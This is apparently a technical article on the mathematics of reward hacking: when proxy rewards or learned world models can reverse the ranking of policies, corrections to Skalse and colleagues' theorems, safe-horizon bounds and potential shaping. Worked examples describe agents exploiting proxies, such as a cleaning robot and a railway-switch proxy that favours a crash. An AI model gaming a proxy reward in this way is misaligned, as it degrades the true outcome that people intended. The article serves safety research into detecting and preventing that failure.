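Varying a single reward entry shows how narrow the simplifications are. In the family [0 3; x 1], x is the reward for action 0 in state 1. The values are x/2 for All-0, 1 for Stay, 3 for All-1 and 3 + x for Switch.

When x lies between 0 and 2, the order from worst to best is All-0, Stay, All-1, Switch. At x = 2, All-0 ties with Stay, which gives the paper's example, with values 1, 1, 3 and 5. At x = 0, Switch ties with All-1, and the values are 0, 1, 3 and 3. These two rewards are simplifications of every reward in between. Above x = 2, All-0 earns more than Stay, and below x = 0, Switch earns less than All-1. If the true reward has x = 1, a proxy with x = 2 is safe, but a proxy with x = 2.01 is hackable, because All-0 then earns 1.005 and Stay earns 1.

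Skalse and colleagues point out that no non-trivial simplification of this order ties Stay with All-1, although they are adjacent in the ranking. If their values are equal, the equation for Switch reduces to J(Switch) = 2J(All-0) − J(Stay). If All-0 remains worse than Stay, Switch is worse than All-0 and drops from first place to last. Switch can avoid this drop only if All-0 also ties with Stay, which makes all four values equal.

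### A safe proxy for finite policy sets

According to Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper, which needed a correction in 2026, any finite policy set with at least two different sets of visit counts has a non-trivial, unhackable and non-equivalent proxy. Deterministic policies are the main application, because an environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many of them.

If the true reward R is trivial, any non-trivial proxy is unhackable with R and not equivalent to it. Otherwise, the proof changes the reward gradually from R to −R, which reverses every strict ranking. Because the values change continuously, two policies cannot switch order without first being tied. The proof stops at the first reward where a strict ranking of R has become a tie. No strict ranking has reversed yet, so this reward is unhackable with R, and the new tie makes it not equivalent to R. Some ties of R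 may have become strict rankings, but unhackability allows that.

The stopping point must not be a trivial reward. The most direct path from R to −R shrinks every reward to zero and then makes it grow with the opposite sign. The first new tie on this path occurs at the zero reward, where all policies tie. The proof therefore needs a path that avoids every trivial reward. In the two-state environment, the designer can rotate the arrow that represents the reward instead of shrinking it. The two directions of rotation lead to the two different simplifications.

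In general, the trivial rewards form a flat subspace of the space of all rewards. A path can go around this subspace unless it has exactly one dimension fewer than the whole space, just as a person can walk around a pole in a room but not around a wall that divides it. Skalse and colleagues argued that two policies with different visit counts are enough to make the subspace at least two dimensions smaller. They counted one condition for each policy, that its value equals a shared constant c. But c can be any number, so two policies impose only one condition, that their values are equal. With only these two policies, the trivial rewards therefore separate R from −R, and every path between them must pass through a trivial reward.

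*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found this gap, and its added condition, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line, closes it. Three policies off a common line impose two separate conditions, and the rest of the original proof then works unchanged. The paper also proves that the requirement is necessary. On a line, every policy π has the value

J(π) = J(π₀) + c(π) · (J(π₁) − J(π₀))

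where π₀ and π₁ are two fixed policies and the number c(π) gives the position of π on the line. The sign of J(π₁) − J(π₀) therefore settles the whole ranking, and two non-trivial rewards on such a set are either equivalent or exact opposites.

In a set of two policies, any tie makes every policy tie, so the only simplifications are trivial. The same can happen in larger sets if they include randomised policies. In the two-state environment, suppose a policy stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and moves with probability 0.25. It makes each move 0.25 times after discounting, which places it at (0.25, 0.25), halfway between All-0 and All-1, so its value under any reward is the average of theirs. If any two of these three policies tie, all three do.

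*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the omission as minor, which is right for deterministic policies. Their visit counts are corners of the set of possible visit counts, so at most two different ones can lie on a line. By the dimension formula, the visit counts of all deterministic policies lie on one line only when there is one state with two actions.

### When a reward can be simplified

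Theorem 2 does not promise a simplification, which must also keep every tie of the true reward. Theorem 3 of the 2022 paper gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite policy set:

1. Sort the policies into groups with equal value under the reward.
2. In each group, pick one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of the other members.
3. Count the independent directions among all these differences, across all groups. Call this number T.
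4. Compare T with D, the dimension of the visit counts of the whole policy set. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when T ≤ D − 2.

Any simplification must give zero reward to each tied direction, so the existing ties remove T of the D dimensions available for choosing a reward, leaving D − T. If only one dimension remains, the designer can only multiply the original reward by a constant, which creates a new tie only if the constant is zero. If two or more remain, the designer can rotate the reward away from its original direction until a new pair of policies ties, and the proof proceeds as for Theorem 2.

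The paper defines D as the number of linearly independent vectors among the visit counts, but with this definition the test contradicts the paper's own computation. In the two-state environment, three of the four lists of visit counts are linearly independent, so D would be 3. The reward [0 3; 2 1] ties one pair of policies, All-0 and Stay, so T = 1, and the test would predict a non-trivial simplification because 1 ≤ 3 − 2. None exists, because any further tie would either join All-0 and Stay to a third policy or tie All-1 with Switch, and either would make all four policies tie.

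The count is one too high because the visit counts always add up to 2, so they lie in a plane that does not pass through the origin, and spanning it takes three vectors. Only differences between visit counts affect the ranking of policies, and these differences span two dimensions. With D = 2, the test agrees with the software. A strict order has T = 0, and 0 ≤ 2 − 2, so it has a non-trivial simplification. An order with one tie has T = 1, so it has none. This confirms the paper's conclusion that some rewards cannot be simplified even when only deterministic policies are considered.

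Such a reward can still have a safe proxy of the kind Theorem 2 guarantees. The true reward [0 3; 2 1] ties Stay and All-0. The proxy [0 3; 1 1] ranks Stay above All-0 and agrees with the true reward on every other pair. This proxy is unhackable, but it is a refinement of the true reward, the opposite of a simplification.

Corollary 3 of the paper applies the test to rewards under which no two policies tie, and states that such a reward has a non-trivial simplification whenever the set contains at least two policies. This is false for a set of exactly two policies, for the same reason that Theorem 2 fails there. T = 0 because there are no ties, but D = 1 because the visit counts differ in only one direction, and 0 ≤ 1 − 2 is false. The corollary also fails for the set containing All-0, All-1 and the policy halfway between them. It holds when the visit counts do not all lie on one line, because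 D is then at least 2.

The corrected test also explains the cleaning robot's behaviour if the list of cleaned rooms replaces visit counts. The eight policies are corners of a cube, so D = 3, and a reward has a non-trivial simplification when T is at most 1. The four pairs that [0, 1, 2] ties all differ only in the attic, so T = 1 and the designer can simplify this reward once more, to [0, 0, 1]. For that reward, T = 2, so only the trivial simplification remains. The reward [1, 1, 1] has no non-trivial simplification. It ties the three policies that clean a single room, which already gives T = 2, and any reward that keeps these ties must give the same value to every room.

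Skalse and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent can walk around an obstacle by several routes. If the routes earn the same reward, the choice of route creates ties among policies that later do different things, but the visit counts differ in the same way each time, so these ties count only once. More generally, they suggest that a less diverse policy set leaves more potential for simplification, because its ordering places fewer constraints on the reward. This is a good guide to T but doesn't account for D, since a set of two policies has hardly any diversity but leaves no potential for simplification.

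### How much the finite-set result offers a designer

Theorem 2 guarantees only one new tie. An environment with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies and more than half a million pairs of them, and a proxy that ties a single pair and matches the true reward on the rest satisfies the theorem. The proof constructs such a proxy from the true reward, which the designer has trouble writing down. The tie is also fragile, since in the family [0 3; x 1] it holds only at x = 2. A slightly smaller x makes the proxy equivalent to the true reward, and a slightly larger x makes it hackable. The theorem also excludes agents that randomise freely. These limits support Skalse's own doubt that the theorem will help much in practice.

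## All stochastic policies: only equivalent or trivial proxies never reverse a ranking

On finite policy sets, a designer can find safe proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. No such proxies exist once the agent may randomise freely. The cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0], which leaves out the kitchen, is safe for the true reward [1, 1, 1] as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Now let the robot clean each room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen always and the bedroom half the time earns a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is now hackable.

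Without randomisation, the proxy gives the same reward for cleaning the attic as for cleaning both other rooms. Cleaning the bedroom less often makes the proxy rank the attic higher, while the true reward still ranks the other two rooms higher. The other safe proxies from the robot's house fail in similar ways. The table gives a reversed pair of policies for each non-trivial proxy, with the true reward first in each bracket and the proxy reward second. These figures, like those above, are new calculations.

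| True reward | Proxy | Policy with the higher proxy reward | Policy with the higher true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | Attic (1, 1) | Kitchen, and bedroom half the time (1.5, 0.5) |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic, and bedroom 20% of the time (1.3, 1.2) | Kitchen (2, 1) |
| [1, 2, 4] | [1, 2, 3] | Attic and bedroom (3, 3) | Kitchen 90% of the time (3.6, 2.7) |
| [1, 2, 4] | [0, 1, 2] | Bedroom 10% of the time (0.2, 0.1) | Attic (1, 0) |
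| [1, 2, 4] | [0, 0, 1] | Kitchen 10% of the time (0.4, 0.1) | Attic and bedroom (3, 0) |

Only the trivial proxy [0, 0, 0] remains safe. Skalse and colleagues proved that the same is true in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

### Mixing the best policy with the worst

The proof is easiest for the set of all non-stationary policies. The policies so far have been stationary, which means that their action probabilities depend only on the current state. A non-stationary policy can also use earlier states and actions. Suppose that two rewards R₁ and R₂ are non-trivial and unhackable on this larger set. The following argument, which fills in a step that Skalse and colleagues leave to the reader, shows that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

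1. Some policy π* is the best under both rewards. To find it, take the policies with the highest J₁ and choose one with the highest J₂ among them. If some other policy had a still higher J₂, its J₁ would be strictly lower, and the rewards would rank the two policies in opposite orders. By the same reasoning, some policy π⊥ is the worst under both.
2. Let the mixture π_λ follow π* for the whole run with probability λ, and π⊥ otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both values rise in a straight line from the worst to the best.
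3. For any policy π, exactly one mixture has the same J₁ as π, and exactly one has the same J₂. Call their probabilities α and β.
4. If α is less than β, the mixture halfway between them has a higher J₁ than π and a lower J₂. If α is greater than β, the opposite holds. Either case is a reversal, so α must equal β.

The number α is the position of π on a scale from the worst policy (0) to the best (1) under R₁, and β is its position under R₂. Since every policy has the same position on both scales, the two rewards give the same ordering. Step 3 needs non-triviality because under a trivial reward all mixtures have the same value, so every mixture matches π and β could be any number.

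The argument also gives a way to find reversals. For the robot's rewards [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0], cleaning everything is the best policy and cleaning nothing is the worst. Cleaning only the attic earns a third of the highest true reward but half of the highest proxy reward, so α = 1/3 and β = 1/2. A robot that cleans the whole house with probability 5/12, halfway between α and β, and otherwise does nothing earns a true reward of 1.25 and a proxy reward of 0.83. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both, so it is worse than the mixed policy under the true reward but better under the proxy.

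In longer tasks, the agent has to pick a policy at random at the start and follow it throughout, which a stationary policy generally cannot do. In the hallway example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent that picks between "always left" and "always right" keeps going in one direction, while an agent that mixes the action probabilities chooses left or right again at every step.

In the two-state environment, suppose the agent earns 4 each time it moves from state 0 to state 1, and nothing otherwise. Always going to state 0 earns 0 and always going to state 1 earns 2, so choosing between these policies with a single coin toss earns 1 on average. Tossing a coin at every step earns 2, because the agent can return to state 0 and collect the reward again.

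One can still mix stationary policies by averaging their visit counts. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these counts, up to a constant factor, as the non-negative solutions of a system of linear equations, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Dividing each action's count in a state by the state's total gives the action probabilities of a stationary policy with the averaged counts. In the two-state example, this policy stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and earns 1, the same as the single coin toss. With such policies in place of the coin tosses, the four steps also prove the result for the set of all stationary policies. Smaller sets need a different proof, because they may not contain the best policy, the worst policy or the mixtures.

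### A small patch of policies is enough

Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper applies to any set of stationary policies that contains an open set. In an open set, any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set, as long as the probabilities in each state still add up to 1. By the theorem, if two rewards are non-trivial and unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, they are equivalent on it.

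The proof first replaces action probabilities with visit counts, because value is linear in visit counts but not in action probabilities. A policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability, because the set must leave room to lower each probability slightly. The policy therefore visits every state, so dividing its visit counts as above recovers its action probabilities. Different policies in the open set thus have different visit counts.

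Visit counts also change continuously with the action probabilities, and both have |S|(|A| − 1) free dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. By invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, the visit counts of an open set of policies then form an open set. In the two-state environment, a stationary policy is a pair of probabilities for changing state, or a point in a square. The visit counts of the policies inside the square fill the inside of the kite, whose corners are the visit counts of the four deterministic policies. From any point inside the kite, a small enough change in any direction in its plane gives the visit counts of another policy.

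Now take two policies π and π′ from the full policy set that tie under R₁. We need to show that they also tie under R₂.

1. The two policies may lie far from the open patch. Choose a policy inside the patch with visit counts f₀, and replace the visit counts f of π with f₀ + δ(f − f₀) for a small positive δ. Do the same for π′. If δ is small enough, both new points lie in the patch. The difference in value between them is δ times the original difference, so a tie remains a tie and a strict ranking remains strict.
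2. The points with the same J₁ as the first new point form a flat surface, called a level plane, with one dimension fewer than the space of visit counts. R₂ has a level plane through the same point. If the two planes differ, they cross there and divide the surroundings into four wedges. In one of these wedges J₁ is higher and J₂ is lower. Because the patch is open, it contains a policy in that wedge, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. The planes must therefore coincide.
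3. The second new point ties with the first under R₁, so it lies on the common plane and also ties with the first under R₂. By the scaling in step 1, π and π′ tie under R₂.

The same argument with the rewards swapped shows that any two policies that tie under R₂ also tie under R₁. So if one policy ranks strictly above another under R₁, the two cannot tie under R₂. Their ranking cannot reverse either, because the pair of rewards is unhackable. The two rewards therefore order the policies the same way.

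Step 2 relies on the non-triviality requirement. A trivial reward gives every point the same value, so it has no separate level plane and no wedge in which it is lower. Without the requirement, pairs such as the robot's [1, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] would be counterexamples to the theorem. A reward that is trivial inside the patch is trivial everywhere, because a linear function that is flat in every direction at one point is flat everywhere.

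The set of all stationary policies contains an open set, the policies that give every action a positive probability. It follows that two non-trivial, unhackable rewards must be equivalent on the set of all stationary policies (Corollary 1). This also rules out non-trivial simplifications, because a simplification is unhackable but never equivalent to the original reward.

The result depends on value being linear in visit counts. Without linearity, two functions can avoid reversing any ranking even though they are not equivalent and neither is trivial. For example, x and max(x, 0) never rank two numbers in opposite orders, but only the second ties all negative numbers. Skalse and colleagues show how averaging breaks such a relationship, using an example in which an agent moves along a line, the true reward follows a bell curve, and the proxy is a step function that seems to simplify it. To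 illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose three locations A, B and C have true rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never reverses the ranking of two locations. But going to A or C with equal probability gives an average true reward of 0.6 and an average proxy reward of 0.5, while staying at B gives 0.4 and 1, so the proxy reverses the ranking of these two policies.

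On infinite policy sets that contain no open set, a proxy that is neither equivalent nor trivial can be safe or hackable, depending on the set. Suppose a slot machine has three levers that pay (3, 2, 1) under the true reward and (3, 1, 1) under the proxy. If the agent may only pull the first lever or mix the second and third, the proxy is safe, because it ties all the mixtures and ranks them below the first lever. If the agent may also mix the first and third levers, the proxy is hackable. Pulling the first lever 40% of the time and the third 60% of the time earns 1.8 under both rewards, while always pulling the second earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues give a similar pair of examples and leave the general case open.

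### Good policies and nearly deterministic ones

Reversals can occur even among good, consistent policies, so a good learning algorithm may not avoid them. Corollary 2 of the 2022 paper shows that only equivalent or trivial proxies never reverse a ranking, even when the policies are restricted in either of two natural ways. One restriction keeps only policies whose value is within some fixed positive distance of the best. The other keeps only policies that take one action in each state with probability at least δ, where δ is less than 1.

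Both sets contain an open patch. To find one, start with a deterministic policy, which must be optimal in the first case, and add a little random exploration. Small further changes then stay within the set. (The printed proof of the second case asks for more noise than δ, when it should ask for little noise, but the corollary is correct.)

The robot illustrates both cases. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], a policy that cleans only the attic and bedroom earns the maximum proxy reward of 2, and its true reward under [1, 1, 1] is also 2. A second policy cleans the whole house 95% of the time and skips the attic the other 5%, so it earns a proxy reward of 1.95 and a true reward of 2.95. Both policies are nearly deterministic and close to optimal under the proxy. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward by 0.05 but lowers the true reward by 0.95.

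The theorem also covers the set of all policies close to a given starting policy. A small neighbourhood limits how much true reward the agent can lose within it, but doesn't prevent reversals.

### Learned world models

An agent can also go wrong if its world model is inaccurate. Many agents plan with such a model, which is a learned estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable if, for a fixed reward, they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. An agent that plans with one model could then switch to a policy that does worse under the other.

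The proof with level planes does not apply directly here, because it compares two rewards on the same visit counts, whereas two transition models give the same policy different visit counts. Value is also not linear in the transition probabilities. The 2026 paper therefore treats a policy's value as a function of its action probabilities. This function is a ratio of two polynomials, so it is smooth and has a gradient, which points in the direction in which value rises fastest. At each policy in an open patch, the gradients of the two value functions can be related in three ways.

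- If they point along different lines, some direction raises J₁ and lowers J₂. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along it give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders.
- If they point in exactly opposite directions, a step along the first gradient has the same effect.
- If they point in the same direction throughout the patch, the two value functions give the same ordering of all policies.

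In the third case, the gradients of J₁ and J₂ line up in one patch of policies. Because both value functions are ratios of polynomials, the gradients then line up at every policy that gives all actions positive probability. The policies with a given J₁ form a connected set, and J₂ is constant along any path within it because the path is always perpendicular to the gradients. J₂ is therefore a function of J₁, and it is increasing because the gradients point the same way. By continuity, this also holds for policies that never take some actions.

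Therefore, any two non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set, including the near-optimal and nearly deterministic sets above. The argument uses only comparisons of value functions, so it also gives a second proof of Theorem 1 for rewards.

A transition model is trivial if every policy has the same value under it, as when all actions have the same effects and the reward depends only on the state. The value function then has zero gradient everywhere, so no change in policy lowers it and the model is never exploitable, however badly it predicts the environment. Transition models therefore need the non-triviality requirement as much as rewards do.

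Theorem 2's guarantee for finite policy sets has no such counterpart, even in its corrected form. The 2026 paper gives a task with two states where it fails for transition models. The agent starts in each state with probability 0.5, and exactly one of the two actions in each state earns 1. The policy set contains three policies:

- one that always takes the rewarded action
- one that never does
- one that takes it only in the first state

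With a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy earns 10 and the second earns 0 under every transition model. The third earns between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on how often it reaches the first state under the model. All transition models therefore give the same ordering, so every pair of them is equivalent. The counterexample is harmless for safety, because no model of this task can be exploited. But it rules out the general guarantee, and the paper leaves open which finite tasks allow a pair that is unexploitable but neither trivial nor equivalent.

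The proof of Theorem 2 has no direct analogue either, because it relies on the negative of a reward, and probabilities have no negatives.

### Allowing small reversals

One response to these results is to ignore small reversals, using the tolerance ε from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε. With this tolerance, an accurate enough model is safe on every policy set if the agent doesn't plan too far ahead.

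The guarantee assumes rewards between 0 and 1. It measures the model error δ by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. δ is the largest such distance over all states and actions. The planning horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), the discounted number of steps. The models are not ε-exploitable if h is at most the safe horizon

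H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11. A discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of 10, is just within the limit.

The formula comes from a known bound on how far a policy's value can differ between two models:

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

Suppose one model values the first of two policies above the second by more than ε, and the other model values the second above the first by more than ε. These two differences add up to more than 2ε. But each policy's value changes by at most B between the models, so the sum is at most 2B. The models therefore cannot be ε-exploitable when B is at most ε, and solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, as expected.

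No better formula is possible using only these quantities. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a trap. One action is safe, and the other leads to the trap with probability 0.01. The two models differ in which action is safe. At a horizon of 11, each model gives a value of 11 to its safe action and 10 to the other, so the models' values for each action differ by exactly 1. At any longer horizon they differ by more.

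As the planning horizon grows, B soon exceeds the tolerance. With the same model error and a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 and B is about 50, half the highest possible value. To extend the safe horizon from 11 to 21 at a tolerance of 1, the designer must cut the model error from 0.01 to 0.0025.

The paper also compares the bound with actual reversals in a three-state environment with a discount factor of 0.9, for policies that take the first action with the same probability in every state. The actual gap is the largest tolerance at which the models remain exploitable.

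| Learned model | Model error δ | Actual gap | Bound B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable, first example | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable, second example | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The second exploitable model is more accurate than the first, but its gap is more than six times as large. The trivial model has a gap of zero despite its error of 0.40. All policies have the same value under a trivial model, so no difference can exceed ε and the model passes the relaxed test at every tolerance.

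The relaxed test also lets through models that are almost trivial. If all policies have values within ε of one another under a model, it passes whatever the true environment is. Requiring non-triviality does not exclude such a model, because one tiny difference in value is enough to meet the requirement. Similarly, a designer could get any reward proxy through a test of this form by dividing it by a large enough number, which shrinks every difference without changing the ordering. The tolerance that Skalse and colleagues suggest avoids this problem because it applies only to differences in true reward, but a trivial proxy still passes.

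### Narrow tasks and broad values

Skalse and colleagues apply Theorem 1 to rewards for narrow tasks. A designer might want a robot to wash dishes without acting against people's wider interests, and hope that rewarding clean dishes is enough. We can treat this narrow reward as a proxy for a true reward that expresses everything people care about. Both rewards are non-trivial and clearly not equivalent, so they are hackable if the robot can choose among all stochastic policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, and that encoding them may be intractable. They also expect rewards learned from human feedback to be almost certainly hackable.

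The inference is valid, but calling a proxy hackable is a weak criticism, because one reversed pair of policies is enough, however small the difference in value and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls its own definition arguably too strict. Because the definition is symmetric, it also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward. These are a concern mainly if they are simple enough for an agent to come across early in training, because the designers might then come to trust the proxy, only for the true reward to fall as optimisation continues.

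Hackability also doesn't mean that hacking will occur. Four of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's nine misspecified proxies did not lower the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that we can't tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. It proposes comparing the agent's performance with a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. By this standard, a robot that fully optimises the hackable proxy [1, 1, 0] is beneficial. It cleans the attic and bedroom and earns a true reward of 2 out of 3, whereas without a robot the house stays dirty and the true reward is 0.

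Several papers weaken the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes the definition as particularly strict, and applies it to only two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. An unhackable proxy then only has to avoid reversing the ranking of those two. This is useful if training ends at the optimal policy, but it gives no assurance about policies that training passes through or stops at before reaching it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests graded measures, including ones based on correlation.

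Skalse and colleagues propose a probabilistic version that would count how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. A related result suggests that even a very low count may not be reassuring. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* considers proxies that assign the correct value to all but a small share of the possible states of the world. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. The proxy agrees with human values on three of them but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so a powerful optimiser will choose that setting. The paper proves that if people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, there is always a catastrophic proxy of this kind that is wrong about only one state. With ten switches, such a proxy would be wrong about one state in 1,024.

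This test has an advantage over tests that look for reversals because it compares values rather than rankings, so a constant proxy fails it whenever the true values vary enough. In the railway example, people value each of the four settings differently, so a constant proxy is wrong about at least three of them.

Because the theorem makes a safe narrow reward unlikely, Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the set of policies, limiting optimisation, or using alternatives to reward maximisation. They list imitation learning, reinforcement learning under constraints, quantilisation and managing the agent's incentives. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* also favours quantilisation. Skalse and colleagues' 2022 paper advises designers who still learn rewards from human feedback to use the learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and to validate that policy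 before deployment.

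## Shaping rewards: different at every step, yet ranking nothing

A constant reward is easy to recognise as trivial, but other trivial rewards vary from step to step and look like useful feedback. The main examples come from potential shaping, a technique for speeding up learning. When an agent earns a reward only at the end of a long task, a designer can add smaller rewards for progress along the way, but these may change which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), and for a move from s to s′ adds

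F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) credits the 1999 paper with the converse, that any other kind of addition changes the optimal policies for some reward and some environment. But an agent that trains on F alone learns nothing, because F gives every policy the same value.

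### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later potential. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first part shrinks to zero as T grows, so the whole run earns −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy π has the value

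J(π) = −E[Φ(s₀)]

We can check this in the two-state environment from earlier, where each action leads to the state with the same number and the discount factor is 0.5. (The figures for this environment here and below are new calculations.) If state 0 has potential 0 and state 1 has potential 2, the shaping rewards are:

| State | Action | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
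| 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 | −1 |

All four rewards differ, but every policy earns −1, the negative of the average potential of the two equally likely starting states. For example, All-0 earns 1.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and Switch earns 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1.

Adding this shaping to the reward [0 3; 2 1] gives [0 4; 0 0], which is nonzero for one state-action pair instead of three. Every policy's value falls by 1, so the policies keep the same ranking and the same gaps in value.

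Total rewards don't show that the shaping reward is trivial. Runs that start in state 0 earn 0 and runs that start in state 1 earn −2, so the totals vary even though no policy does better than another. This variation can also mislead people who compare two rewards by correlating their totals on the same runs. Gleave and colleagues tested that method on a simulated point that moves along a line from random starting positions. The method gave a distance of 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a reward and its shaped version, although the two are equivalent. Large enough potentials at the starting states can make any two rewards appear almost identical or almost opposite under this method.

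The cancellation also depends on the run never stopping. If the designer ends each run after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent can gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. In the two-state environment, this term hardly matters after ten steps, since 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.99 and runs of 100 steps, about 37% of the final potential remains, so the shaping reward is no longer trivial.

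### One dimension of trivial rewards for each state

If the policy set contains all stationary policies and we average each reward over the possible next states, every trivial reward is a shaping reward. To see why, take a trivial reward R and a policy that gives every action a positive probability. Let V(s) be the discounted reward that this policy expects from state s onwards. If some action in s were better than the policy's average there, taking it more often would raise the policy's value, and R would not be trivial. So every action must be exactly average:

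R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] = V(s)

Rearranging gives R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which is potential shaping with Φ = −V. For example, if a robot gets a point for each sunny day and can't affect the weather, its reward is a shaping reward. The potential of each day's weather is minus the expected discounted number of sunny days from then on.

A potential Φ assigns one number to each state. Different potentials give different shaping rewards, because a run from s earns −Φ(s), which determines the potential of s. The trivial rewards therefore form a subspace with |S| dimensions. This agrees with the earlier dimension count for visit counts. Rewards have |S||A| dimensions and visit counts vary in only |S|(|A| − 1) directions, which leaves |S| directions that affect no comparison between policies.

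The constant rewards form a line in this subspace. Gleave and colleagues note that a reward of c at every step is potential shaping with potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. In the two-state environment, the space of rewards has four dimensions, and the trivial rewards form a plane in it. The shaping reward [0 1; −2 −1] lies in that plane but not on the line of constant rewards.

The word "constant" in the 2022 abstract by Skalse and colleagues thus covers only one of the |S| dimensions of trivial rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explicitly distinguish constant rewards from trivial ones and remark that non-constant trivial rewards always exist. The exception is an environment with a single state, such as the slot machine, where only constant rewards are trivial on the set of all policies.

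Trivial directions are even more common if the reward can also depend on the next state. With 32 states and 4 actions, such a reward consists of 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, but the ranking of policies depends on only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions. Changes in the other 4,000 dimensions don't affect the ranking.

### Removing the shaping before comparing rewards

Because so many differences between rewards have no effect on the ranking, subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that ignore these differences. The name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison, and the calculation has three steps:

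1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by shifting reward among possible next states.
2. **Normalise.** Divide the representative by its length, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect.
3. **Compare.** Measure the distance between the two results.

One way to canonicalise is to pick any fixed policy and work out its expected reward V(s) from each state. The canonical reward for taking action a in state s is then

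c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

This is what the agent gains by taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start. In the two-state environment, suppose the fixed policy is Stay. Under [0 3; 2 1], Stay earns 0 from state 0 and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 from state 1. The canonical reward for moving from state 0 to state 1 is 3 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 4, and the other three entries are zero. This gives [0 4; 0 0], the shaped reward from above. Canonicalising that reward leaves it unchanged, so the method correctly treats the two rewards as the same.

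Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper uses a standard version of the distance, in which the canonical form is the shortest representative. For both [0 3; 2 1] and [0 4; 0 0], this is [−1.6 1.2; 0.8 −0.4]. Its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 2.19, compared with 3.74 and 4 for the original rewards. The standard distance is half the straight-line distance between the two normalised rewards. It is 0 for equivalent non-trivial rewards, 1 for a reward and its negative, and about 0.71 for rewards whose canonical forms are perpendicular.

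### Where a trivial reward lies

The canonical form of a trivial reward is zero in every entry. With the fixed-policy method, this is because no action is better or worse than following the policy. The next step would divide zero by zero, so the definition makes an explicit exception and leaves a zero canonical form unchanged.

Normalising places every non-trivial reward on a sphere of radius 1 and leaves trivial rewards at the centre. The standard version of the distance is half the straight-line distance, so a trivial reward is 0.5 from every non-trivial reward, including both a reward for curing patients and its negative. Two trivial rewards are correctly at distance 0, since both rank all policies equally.

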